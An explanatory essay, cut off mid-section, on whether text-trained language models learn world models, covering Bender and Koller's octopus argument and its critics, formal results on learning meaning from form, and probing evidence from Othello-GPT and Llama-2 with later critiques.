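# Do language models learn world models? The linguists' grounding critique and the interpretability evidence

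## The linguists' argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually a piece of text. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text. A program then adjusts the network's internal settings to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step billions of times. The procedure never supplies an object, a picture or an explanation of what a word refers to, and researchers disagree about how much a network can learn from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

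Much of the later evidence comes from studying activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to read a chosen fact from these numbers. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. If a probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use it. So researchers also run interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

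A world model, in the plain sense, is an internal state that tracks the state of whatever produced the data. A latent feature is a fact about the world that the data reflect but do not explicitly include. For example, a list of moves in a board game does not give the current positions of the pieces, but anyone who knows the rules can work them out.

### Form, meaning and understanding

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) objected to their colleagues' habit of writing that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" text. They argued from a set of definitions that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

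Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is the process of recovering i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a room that the speaker and listener share, but an intent can also concern an abstract world, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

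Conventional or "standing" meaning lies between the two. It is the part of meaning that stays constant across every context in which people use an expression. A second set of pairs, C ⊆ E × S, joins each expression e to a conventional meaning s. Bender and Koller don't commit to a particular linguistic theory of what s looks like, and require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way to test its truth against a model of the world. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. The intent can differ greatly from the standing meaning. In the advice never to ask "two China trips" to the same party, the listener has to infer that a phrase for a journey refers to a person who has just come back from one.

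Bender and Koller conclude that text gives a learner too little signal to acquire M, which pairs expressions with communicative intents, or C, which pairs them with standing meanings, because text contains only the expressions.

### The octopus, the code and the photographs

The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

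At first the messages are small talk about the day, and the octopus may well get by, because such chat is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Bender and Koller therefore grant that a system trained on form can be a fluent chatbot, so fluency is poor evidence of understanding.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and could not build a catapult. But he may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. If A accepts the answer, she supplies its meaning herself, because people who write English sentences normally intend something by them and she assumes that this correspondent does too.

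Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs to know how to make a weapon from them. A stock reply would not help, because a useful answer requires accurately mapping words to things, as well as reasoning and some invention. If A survived, the octopus's failure to give such an answer would expose him.

The bear scene tests both knowledge of what words refer to and ingenuity in an emergency. Two narrower cases remove the need for ingenuity. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and must then say what a given program will output. In a programming language, the meaning of an expression is the function from inputs to outputs that the program computes, so the distinction between standing meaning and intent hardly arises. In the second, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs,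 with nothing to connect the two, and must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and say that the unfairness serves to show readers exactly what the training data lack. The photo case also illustrates that data about the world are not enough if nothing links them to the words.

The linguists also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it. Short sessions with a live speaker taught infants to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but broadcasts did not. This is good evidence about children, but we can infer rather little from it about a learner that reads more text than any person could and learns from it differently.

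### Objections that the paper answers

Bender and Koller argue that the quantity of text is irrelevant, since the octopus may listen for as long as he likes. They add that he could not get by on memorised replies, because people keep forming new intents and he would need infinitely many replies. This argument addresses memorising but not a learner that extracts general regularities from the text and applies them to new sentences, and most of the later dispute concerns such learners.

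Their answer about code is weaker. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code which assert that a function returns a stated result for a stated input, and GitHub contains many of them. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but say its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding, where grounding is whatever connects words to the things they are about. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, replies that developers don't need to single out the tests, because a model already learns to predict them as part of next-word prediction. Programmers nearly always assert things that are true, so predicting what follows "assertEquals(f(x)," is usually the same task as computing f on x. Michael seems right about this, which leaves open only whether such clues are sufficient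 for learning meaning.

Bender and Koller argue that the representations networks form internally capture similarity between words, which only weakly reflects meaning. In their view, these representations are not standing meanings, because they have no interpretation, and they are not intents, because nobody could build a coconut catapult from them. The paper came out before researchers reported a game board inside Othello-GPT and map coordinates inside Llama-2, findings that bear directly on this argument.

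By 2018, some systems could learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. The linguists acknowledge that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if such systems ever became as accurate as those trained on paired translations. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding. This weakens the concession, because the same result could either refute their argument or merely remove translation from the list of tasks that require understanding.

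### The definition and the forecast

The paper claims that the training data do not contain meaning and that meaning cannot be learned from them. The first claim follows from the definitions. If meaning is a set of pairs, and the data hold only the first member of each pair, then the data do not contain meaning, and no experiment could overturn this. The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because statistical methods often recover quantities that nobody observed. Michael reports that several researchers raised this objection at the time. A model may learn the structure of the hidden states behind its data and lack only the mapping from its own labels to the true ones.

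Michael's example is colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what the ends of the scales are. When he swims ashore and A shows him something light, something warm and so on, he can immediately use "lavender" correctly. Michael's answer is that the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. If so, text can supply a large share of what a speaker knows, and the part it cannot supply may be small. A defender of the thesis can accept all this and still insist that there is no meaning at all without the small part, but then the disagreement is about how to use the word "meaning".

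The other claim is the behavioural prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Michael observes that this is hard to refute because it requires only that some failing test exist. Bender said in the conference discussion that the octopus was meant to show what the input lacks, not to serve as a diagnostic.

In the appendices, though, Bender and Koller tested a specific model on the bear emergency: GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. It responded to the plain cry for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt, in which a castaway asks a survivalist the question, produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, or to strap the sticks to one's chest and flee. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number.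 They wrote that the task was beyond GPT-2 and that they would argue it was beyond "any pure LM".

The arithmetic forecast failed within months. Michael relates that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried such sums on GPT-3, a larger model also trained purely on next-word prediction, and it got them right. Guerzhoy, who teaches Bender and Koller's paper to undergraduates, argues in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) that the forecast overlooked the role of a preference for simple theories. Astronomers, like the octopus, began with observations they did not understand. Unlike the octopus, they could influence which observations they made, and this may affect how fast a learner arrives at the right theory. With or without that influence, a preference for simple theories can help a learner choose among the many that fit. A network with a similar preference could settle on addition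 as the simplest account of the sums in its data. Guerzhoy concludes only that there is no clear reason to think this impossible, and the analogy supports little more than that.

The bear example is less clear-cut. GPT-3 also gave sensible advice when prompted carefully, and the chat models of 2026 do so routinely. Michael does not count GPT-3's success as a refutation, because the scene was meant to represent coping with something new and the web is full of advice about bears. He also thinks GPT-2's absurd replies reveal little about what the network had learned. It was trained to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a bear attack may well go on as a silly story.

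Today's models are also a poor test of the thesis because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction. They accept that meaning could conceivably be learned once other signals accompany the text, such as photographs, records of whether a dialogue succeeded, and datasets in which people have labelled how two sentences relate. Developers now train leading models on images, human ratings of answers and the results of running code, all of which fall outside the argument. The argument therefore does not show that current assistants cannot understand, and their success does not refute it. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model acting as an agent receives feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete" when it deletes a file and then can no longer open it. They think this weakens the octopus argument's premise. They also note that the feedback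 arrives mostly as text, that it changes the network permanently only if developers later train on it, and that to their knowledge nobody has tested whether it alters the network's representations.

### When meaning can be recovered from text

A series of papers formalised the argument. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) started from the unit-test objection. They imagined a learner that can ask an oracle, which always answers truthfully, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle stands for all the assertions in an unlimited supply of code. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many questions, it represents each expression so that a second procedure, without access to the oracle, can always tell from the representations whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

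Success is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in plain arithmetic. The proof uses an algorithm that goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each one equals a given expression, and records the position of the first that does. Two expressions receive the same number exactly when they have the same value, and this holds in every context because context never changes a value.

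Once values can shift with context, success may be impossible. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small Python-like languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. A function in each program returns True if a visible number n is below m. The learner can ask whether the function equals True for values of n such as 5 or 1,000, but only for finitely many. If every answer is yes, m may be infinite or just above the largest n tried, and the learner cannot tell which.

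This impossibility result depends on requiring the learner to be right for every n, with no upper limit. The same paper notes that if n has an upper limit, a binary search finds what the learner needs in a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of that limit. The paper also states that it proves nothing about natural languages, though it predicts they will be harder. The positive result is limited too, because knowing that "2+6" and "8" are equal relates two expressions to each other without connecting either to something outside language, as the linguists' definition requires.

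Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested the theory on real networks. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on hundreds of millions of true equations between formulas of propositional logic, then trained a probe to judge from the activations whether two unseen formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the same probe on an untrained network. When they altered the language so that surrounding symbols could reverse an expression's value, accuracy fell to 79.9%. The probe did no better than chance when the training data lacked trivial equations of the form a=a.

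Ordinary prose contains few equations, so a further paper looked for a different clue, the habits of people who write in order to inform. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether text probabilities reveal entailment. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. Take first a crude writer who picks at random among the sentences he believes. Having written x, he can always repeat x, but he can write y only in situations where y is also true. So x entails y exactly when

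p(xy) = p(xx),

that is, when the text "x, then y" is as probable as "x, then x again". More realistic writers weigh the information a sentence gives the reader against the effort of producing it. For them the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is as pointless after x as it would be after itself.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly and writers who gain nothing by repeating themselves. Using raw sentence counts, the paper estimates that a test on four-word sentences needs about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, while ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷. A network might need fewer because it can generalise, but the formula relies on the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. This happens so rarely that ordinary training does little to make a network's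 estimate of that probability accurate.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then ran the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2. It detected entailment better than chance on four broad collections of sentence pairs, and more reliably with better models. However, the theory predicts that writers avoid sentences the text already implies, so the models should have rated such sentences as less likely, and they rated them as more likely. A search of books, news and reviews suggested that this is because people restate and explain far more than the theory's idealised writer does. About 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences were implied by the five before them, whereas the theory allowed for roughly one in 100,000.

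Text probabilities therefore carry more information about how the meanings of sentences relate than the octopus story would lead one to expect. But the reversed sign also gives the linguists some support. The researchers used sentence pairs that people had already labelled as entailing or not to find out which sign indicates entailment, and a learner with only text has no such labels.

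## The interpretability case: a game board and a world map inside the network

Tests on sentence probabilities use only a network's output. Interpretability researchers look for a world model in the network's activations. This is easiest when they know exactly what world produced the data, as they do with a board game. The best-known results, from 2022 and 2023, concern a small purpose-built network and the Llama-2 models, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

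### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Two discs of each colour occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs that may be several tiles away, and those colours can change many times in a game.

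Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as E3, D3, C4. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile except the central four, which are filled at the start of the game. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board at all. The network has eight layers, each of which outputs 512 activations for every move. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not strategy.

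On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Black has four possible opening moves, so to check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another on 20 million games that excluded one opening, C5, and thus a quarter of the possible games. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some test positions had probably come up in training, but the network received only the moves.

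Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the network's activations after a given move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but they were still wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have one hidden layer, were wrong 11.3% of the time after the network's first layer and 1.7% after the seventh.

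A powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board itself from information about the moves in the activations, a problem that linear probes mostly avoid. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps address this. Random activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on them. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to read.

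### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network's predictions depend on the board that the probe reads, the researchers edited it. They gave the network a partial game, read the board from the activations with the probe, and chose one disc to flip, for example the one on E6. They then left the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the altered board, B′:

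x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, p(x) for the probe's reading of them, L for the mismatch between that reading and B′, and α for the step size.

One edit is not enough, because the next layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board, and partly restores the old colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every remaining layer, and got the best results when they started at the fourth. They explain that earlier layers do not yet contain a reliable representation of the board, and that starting near the end leaves too little computation to turn the new board into new moves.

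If the altered board allows N legal moves, the test takes the network's N most probable moves and counts as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edits and 0.12 after them. The team repeated the test on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more convincing because the network could not have learned from its training games what usually follows such a position.

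The same technique shows which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the random-game network, the discs that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the pattern was less clear and the probes were less accurate.

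Kenneth Li retold the experiment as a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves itself. One of the players later finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the crow has access only to form, but people can inspect what it has built from that form. Li claims that the crow has a representation of the game that people can read and deliberately change, which is more than the similarity between words that the linguists expected such networks to capture. He makes no claim about whether the crow "understands" the game.

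### "Mine" and "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because a network's layers read their input largely through weighted sums. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the same rules apply to each. Its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), not directly whether it is black or white.

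Three moves are enough to see the difference. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white.

| Move | Next to play | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black E3, flips E4 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| White D3, flips D4 | Black | white, theirs | black, mine |
| Black C4, flips D4 back | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |

The disc on D4 changes colour twice but always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. The disc on E5 stays black, but its label relative to the player about to move changes from "theirs" to "mine" and back.

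Suppose the activations contain a number s for each tile, equal to +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". For D4, s is −1 after all three moves. A linear probe for "theirs" can be right each time just by detecting that s is negative. A probe for "black" receives the same −1 each time, but the correct output is black, then white, then black.

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from s even if it also uses whose turn it is. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Over these three moves t happens to give D4's colour, but over many games all four combinations of s and t occur for that tile. A disc is black exactly when s and t have the same sign. A linear probe computes a·s + b·t + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give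 a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine s and t in the required way, which is probably how the nonlinear probes succeeded.

In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes for black, white and empty were right about 75% of the time, close to the expected score of a probe that identified empty tiles and picked the colour of the rest at random. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end of the network, slightly above the best nonlinear probe. A baseline that chose each tile's most common state at that point in the game scored 61.8%. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the sequence to another, draw only on every other move, which means they use the moves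 of only one player.

The linear probes made the edits much simpler. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction, a fixed list of 512 numbers, to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' repeated adjustments. Pushing the activations towards "empty" erased a disc, and the predictions changed to match. The network also tracks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this signal affects the predictions too, though the edit is less complete.

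Nanda and colleagues say that the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, the probes also become less accurate. The network may be using shortcuts, since most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves by then. But it still uses the board, because edits cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11 even in positions after move 30. The researchers suggest that several mechanisms produce the predictions together.

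A probe finds only what its designer thinks to look for. Othello-GPT's activations seemed to encode the board nonlinearly until someone trained probes with different labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a feature. Finding a feature in Othello-GPT is also little evidence of how common such features are in other models. Othello-GPT has one narrow task, and two directions for each of 64 tiles take up only 128 of its 512 dimensions. A general language model has to predict text on every subject, so a detailed world model might not be worth the same share of its capacity.

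### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in ordinary language models by trying to extract a map from them. They compiled six datasets of names with known places or dates and ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they saved the activations at the name's last token, where the network has processed the whole name. They then trained linear probes on the activations for some of the names to predict latitude and longitude or a date, penalising large weights to discourage memorising, and tested the probes on the other names.

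The scores below are for names outside the probes' training data, at a layer 60% of the way through each network. R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Names (number) | Predicted quantity | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (39,585) | coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
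| Places in the US (29,997) | coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City (19,838) | coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (37,539) | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (31,321) | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (28,389) | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher on every dataset. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The New York dataset was by far the hardest, as you would expect from a list with many obscure schools and bridges. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes did worse, so linear probes seem to be enough here.

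Asking for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably. Headlines became easier to date when the researchers added a full stop and read the activations there, perhaps because the network summarizes the sentence at that point.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could reach a high R² even if the network contained no map. Llama-2 probably has features such as "in France" and "in Japan". A probe could learn each country's latitude from its training labels and place every city near the middle of its country, so the geography would come from the probe. To test for this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training. They then measured the share of other predictions that fell nearer to a place's true location than its own prediction did, which would be 0.5 at random.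 For the largest model, this share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was withheld. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance, for New York boroughs.

The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as regions that cross national borders, could produce the same result. Missing centuries barely affected the dating of historical figures (0.115 against 0.119), although a probe can fill the gap from the centuries on either side.

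A probe might have learned separate rules for cities and for lakes, so the researchers also tested probes on types of entity withheld from training. Errors on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, but errors on songs, films and books rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probes could also have memorised answers, since they had thousands of weights. When the researchers restricted them to the combinations of activations that vary most, a few weights were enough to put places and dates in roughly the right order, but exact values needed more. This again fits an internal map in unfamiliar coordinates, though later reanalyses question how much of the overall score goes beyond word statistics.

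### From a map to its use

The probes had learned from labelled coordinates, so Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some whose activity follows an entity's location or date across all the entity types in the data. These "space neurons" and "time neurons" developed through next-token prediction alone, so they are better evidence than the probes are that the network itself organises names by place and time.

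Gurnee and Tegmark ran two small causal tests on individual space and time neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the first, they fixed a time neuron at different values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, film and book appeared, and found that this could change the prediction in all three cases. In the second, they set one neuron at a time to zero and looked for the passages where predictions worsened most. With one space neuron off, the model became far worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. With a time neuron off, several of the worst cases were sentences about singles from the early 1990s. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten largest effects for each neuron, so the results show that the neurons affect some predictions but not how much they matter in general.

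Gurnee and Tegmark did not run an equivalent of the Othello edit, which would involve moving a city on the internal map and checking every answer that depends on its location. They call causal intervention the natural next step, but report that the models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without multi-step reasoning. This makes it hard to know which outputs an edit should change. The evidence that Llama-2 uses its map is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board.

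Gurnee and Tegmark reworded the paper's main claim accordingly. In the abstract of the first version, from October 2023, they concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the final version, from March 2024, they credit the models with the "basic ingredients of a world model" and call for further investigation. They add in the text that they conjecture, but do not show, that these representations underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction.

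## Do the probes find a model of the world or word statistics?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper soon after its first version appeared in October 2023. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that activations can correlate with a place's location without representing it, because the way people write about places already reflects where they are. For example, Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Researchers had already recovered rough geography from text with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017.

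Marcus also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noticed that the probe's map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis asked whether Llama-2 would use such a misplaced position to work out the distance to another city. He bet heavily that it would not, and took this as evidence that the network does not use the map. He also complained that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never meet. That fault comes from the probe, because Gurnee and Tegmark trained it to output longitude as a single number. The probe may also be partly responsible for the cities in the Atlantic, because a regression with little information about a place predicts a position near the average of the possibilities. That leaves the charges that the map is a by-product of word statistics and that the network does not use it.

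### What would count as a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a definition that makes both charges testable. All three had worked on the original Othello study. They divide a network into a stage that turns the input X into activations Z and a stage that turns Z into the output Y. They say Z contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can extract from it a simplified description M of the world that produced the input.

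Many trivial cases satisfy this, so they add three conditions. The world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can read M straight from the input. It must be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function can read M from the output. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry fails this condition because its task requires it to carry information about mood. The model must also be *causal*, meaning that some aspect of the output depends on M in a predictable way. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracks the writer's mood. When researchers fixed this neuron at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and at another value it wrote positive ones.

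Good performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a world model. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in calling the table a model of the game. They partly agree with Marcus about geography. They say more work would be needed to show that Llama-2's map is learned, because counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of where places are.

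The input is harder to define here than in Othello. Llama-2 received only a name, such as "Kyoto", while co-occurrence counts are found in the training text. So the map would not count as "learned" if a simple predictor could locate places from the spelling of their names, or from word counts in a large body of text. Two 2026 studies tested these possibilities.

### Locating places without a language model

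In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well predictors that use only spelling could match the probes. Garg counted the runs of two to four characters in each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and trained predictors on the counts. The best predictor's score is the floor, which a probe must beat to show anything about the network. Garg then calculated how much of the headroom, the distance between the floor and a perfect score of 1, each published probe score covered.

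| Places | Floor from spelling (R²) | Llama-2 7B (R²) | Llama-2 70B (R²) | Share of headroom, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |

The spelling of an entry reveals a surprising amount about where the place is, partly because some entries include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, Llama-2 clearly adds information beyond spelling for the world and US places. This isn't true for New York, where borough names and numbers in the entries predict location about as well as the largest model does.

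Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a harder test based on word counts. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. He averaged the lists for the words in a name and trained the same kind of linear probe on the result. Two places that share a name get the same average, so he also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. Neither method processes the name in context.

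The table gives his results for 5,984 places not used to train the probes. Paired figures give latitude first, then longitude. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

| Source of the numbers | R² | Median error | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
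| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Fixed vectors for identified places match Pythia's R² and come within about 0.11 of Llama-2's. For year of death, fixed vectors score 0.80 and Llama-2 scores 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable. Some of the words that contribute to these scores are easy to interpret. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities such as "purdue".

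R² flatters all of these maps. A predictor that is told only the country, and always answers with the average position of that country's places, reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. To see why, take four towns, two in a northern country at latitudes 54 and 66, and two in an equatorial country at −6 and 6. The overall average is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to 24² + 36² + 36² + 24² = 3,744. If we guess each country's average instead, 60 or 0, every guess is 6 degrees out and the squared errors add up to 4 × 6² = 144. So

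R² = 1 − 144/3,744 ≈ 0.96.

Every guess is nearly 700 km off, and the guesses don't distinguish which of two towns in the same country is further north. Real countries are likewise small compared with the distances between them, so R² mostly measures whether a probe puts places in the right country. Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the country the place is actually in, which erased all order within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

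Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve. The advantage looks more substantial when measured in kilometres, because Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the Wikipedia vectors'. One of his supplementary tests also favours Llama-2. He removed everything in its activations that could be predicted linearly from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. It was still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the static embeddings could predict. An ordinary probe mainly fits differences between countries, so it understates how much finer geography the activations contain.

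He also withheld whole continents from the probes' training data. Every method then did worse than guessing the average position of the withheld places. Without the Americas, the Llama-2 probe missed their longitudes by a median of 152.5 degrees. This shows that the probes do not extract a globe that extends to places outside their training data. But a linear probe can extrapolate only along straight lines, so it would fail in the same way if the network's internal map were curved.

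Barenholtz presents the Wikipedia vectors as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance, but he does not claim that language models lack world models. The vectors have an unfair advantage, because he supplied the identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to work out from the name, and because the place names come from Wikipedia. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and he did not test whether networks use the information the probes extract.

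### Why counting words produces a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why we should expect to find maps in word embeddings. Its main assumption is that how often two place names occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between the places.

Suppose three evenly spaced towns, West, Middle and East, lie along a road. Give each pair an association score that falls with distance: 2 for a town with itself, 1.41 for neighbours and 0 for the two ends. An embedding method looks for a list of numbers for each town such that multiplying two towns' lists entry by entry, and adding up, gives their score. These lists work:

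- West: (−1, 1)
- Middle: (0, 1.41)
- East: (1, 1)

West and Middle give (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1.41) = 1.41, and West and East give (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0. The first entries, −1, 0 and 1, are a map of the road, although the method used only association scores. All other pairs of numbers that fit the scores equally well are rotations or mirror images of these, so a linear probe can still recover the map.

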